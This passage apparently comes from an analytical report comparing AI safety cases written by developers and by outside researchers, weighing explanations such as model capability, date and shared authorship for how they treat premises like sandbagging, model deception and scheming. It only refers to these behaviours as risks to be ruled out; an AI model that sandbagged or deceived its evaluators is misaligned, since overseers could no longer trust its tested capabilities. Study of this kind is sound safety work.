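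The risk under discussion changed as well. Sandbagging matters a great deal in an argument that a model is incapable of harm, but less in the misuse example, which starts by accepting that the model is dangerous without safeguards. Similarly, in Buhl's work, deception by the model matters much more in the debate sketch than in the cyber template.

These comparisons are limited because every document in the table has four to seven authors, and outsiders cannot tell which of them wrote a particular premise or argued against it.

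### Rival explanations

Model capability explains some differences that might otherwise look institutional. Google DeepMind and AISI both worked on inability arguments in 2024 or 2025. By the end of 2026, Google was relying on broader evidence, and AISI's tests had ruled out such an argument for two models. As the models improved, a company and a government institute therefore moved in the same direction. Anthropic expects this change, and says an early safety case against sabotage may rely heavily on the model's limitations but will need other support as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

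Most of the developers' documents came later than the outsiders' sketches, so the effects of date and institution are hard to separate. A difference between the two groups could reflect what people knew in each period, or the developers' need to reach a decision about a real model.

Shared authors, ideas and funders probably make the groups look more alike than they otherwise would, for example in their common interest in scheming, so they are a poor explanation for the differences. Feakins and colleagues found that none of the works they surveyed had been formally peer reviewed, so peer review hasn't imposed a common standard.

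There are also too few documents to support a firm conclusion. Without the outside review of Google DeepMind's case, the comparison on the sandbagging premise covers five documents, two by developers and three by outsiders. Two of the outsiders' documents treat sandbagging as a research target, and neither of the developers' does. If those two research targets were assigned to the five documents at random, both would go to outsiders 30% of the time. Even a perfect division, with all three outsiders' documents proposing research and neither of the developers' doing so, would occur by chance 10% of the time.

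Grosse's sketches of hypothetical models, written from inside a developer, help only a little in judging whether commercial interest explains the differences. A complete safety case for a real frontier model, written by an outside organisation using the developer's evidence, would be more informative. If that organisation also turned unsettled premises into assumptions, the need to reach a verdict would be a better explanation than commercial interest.
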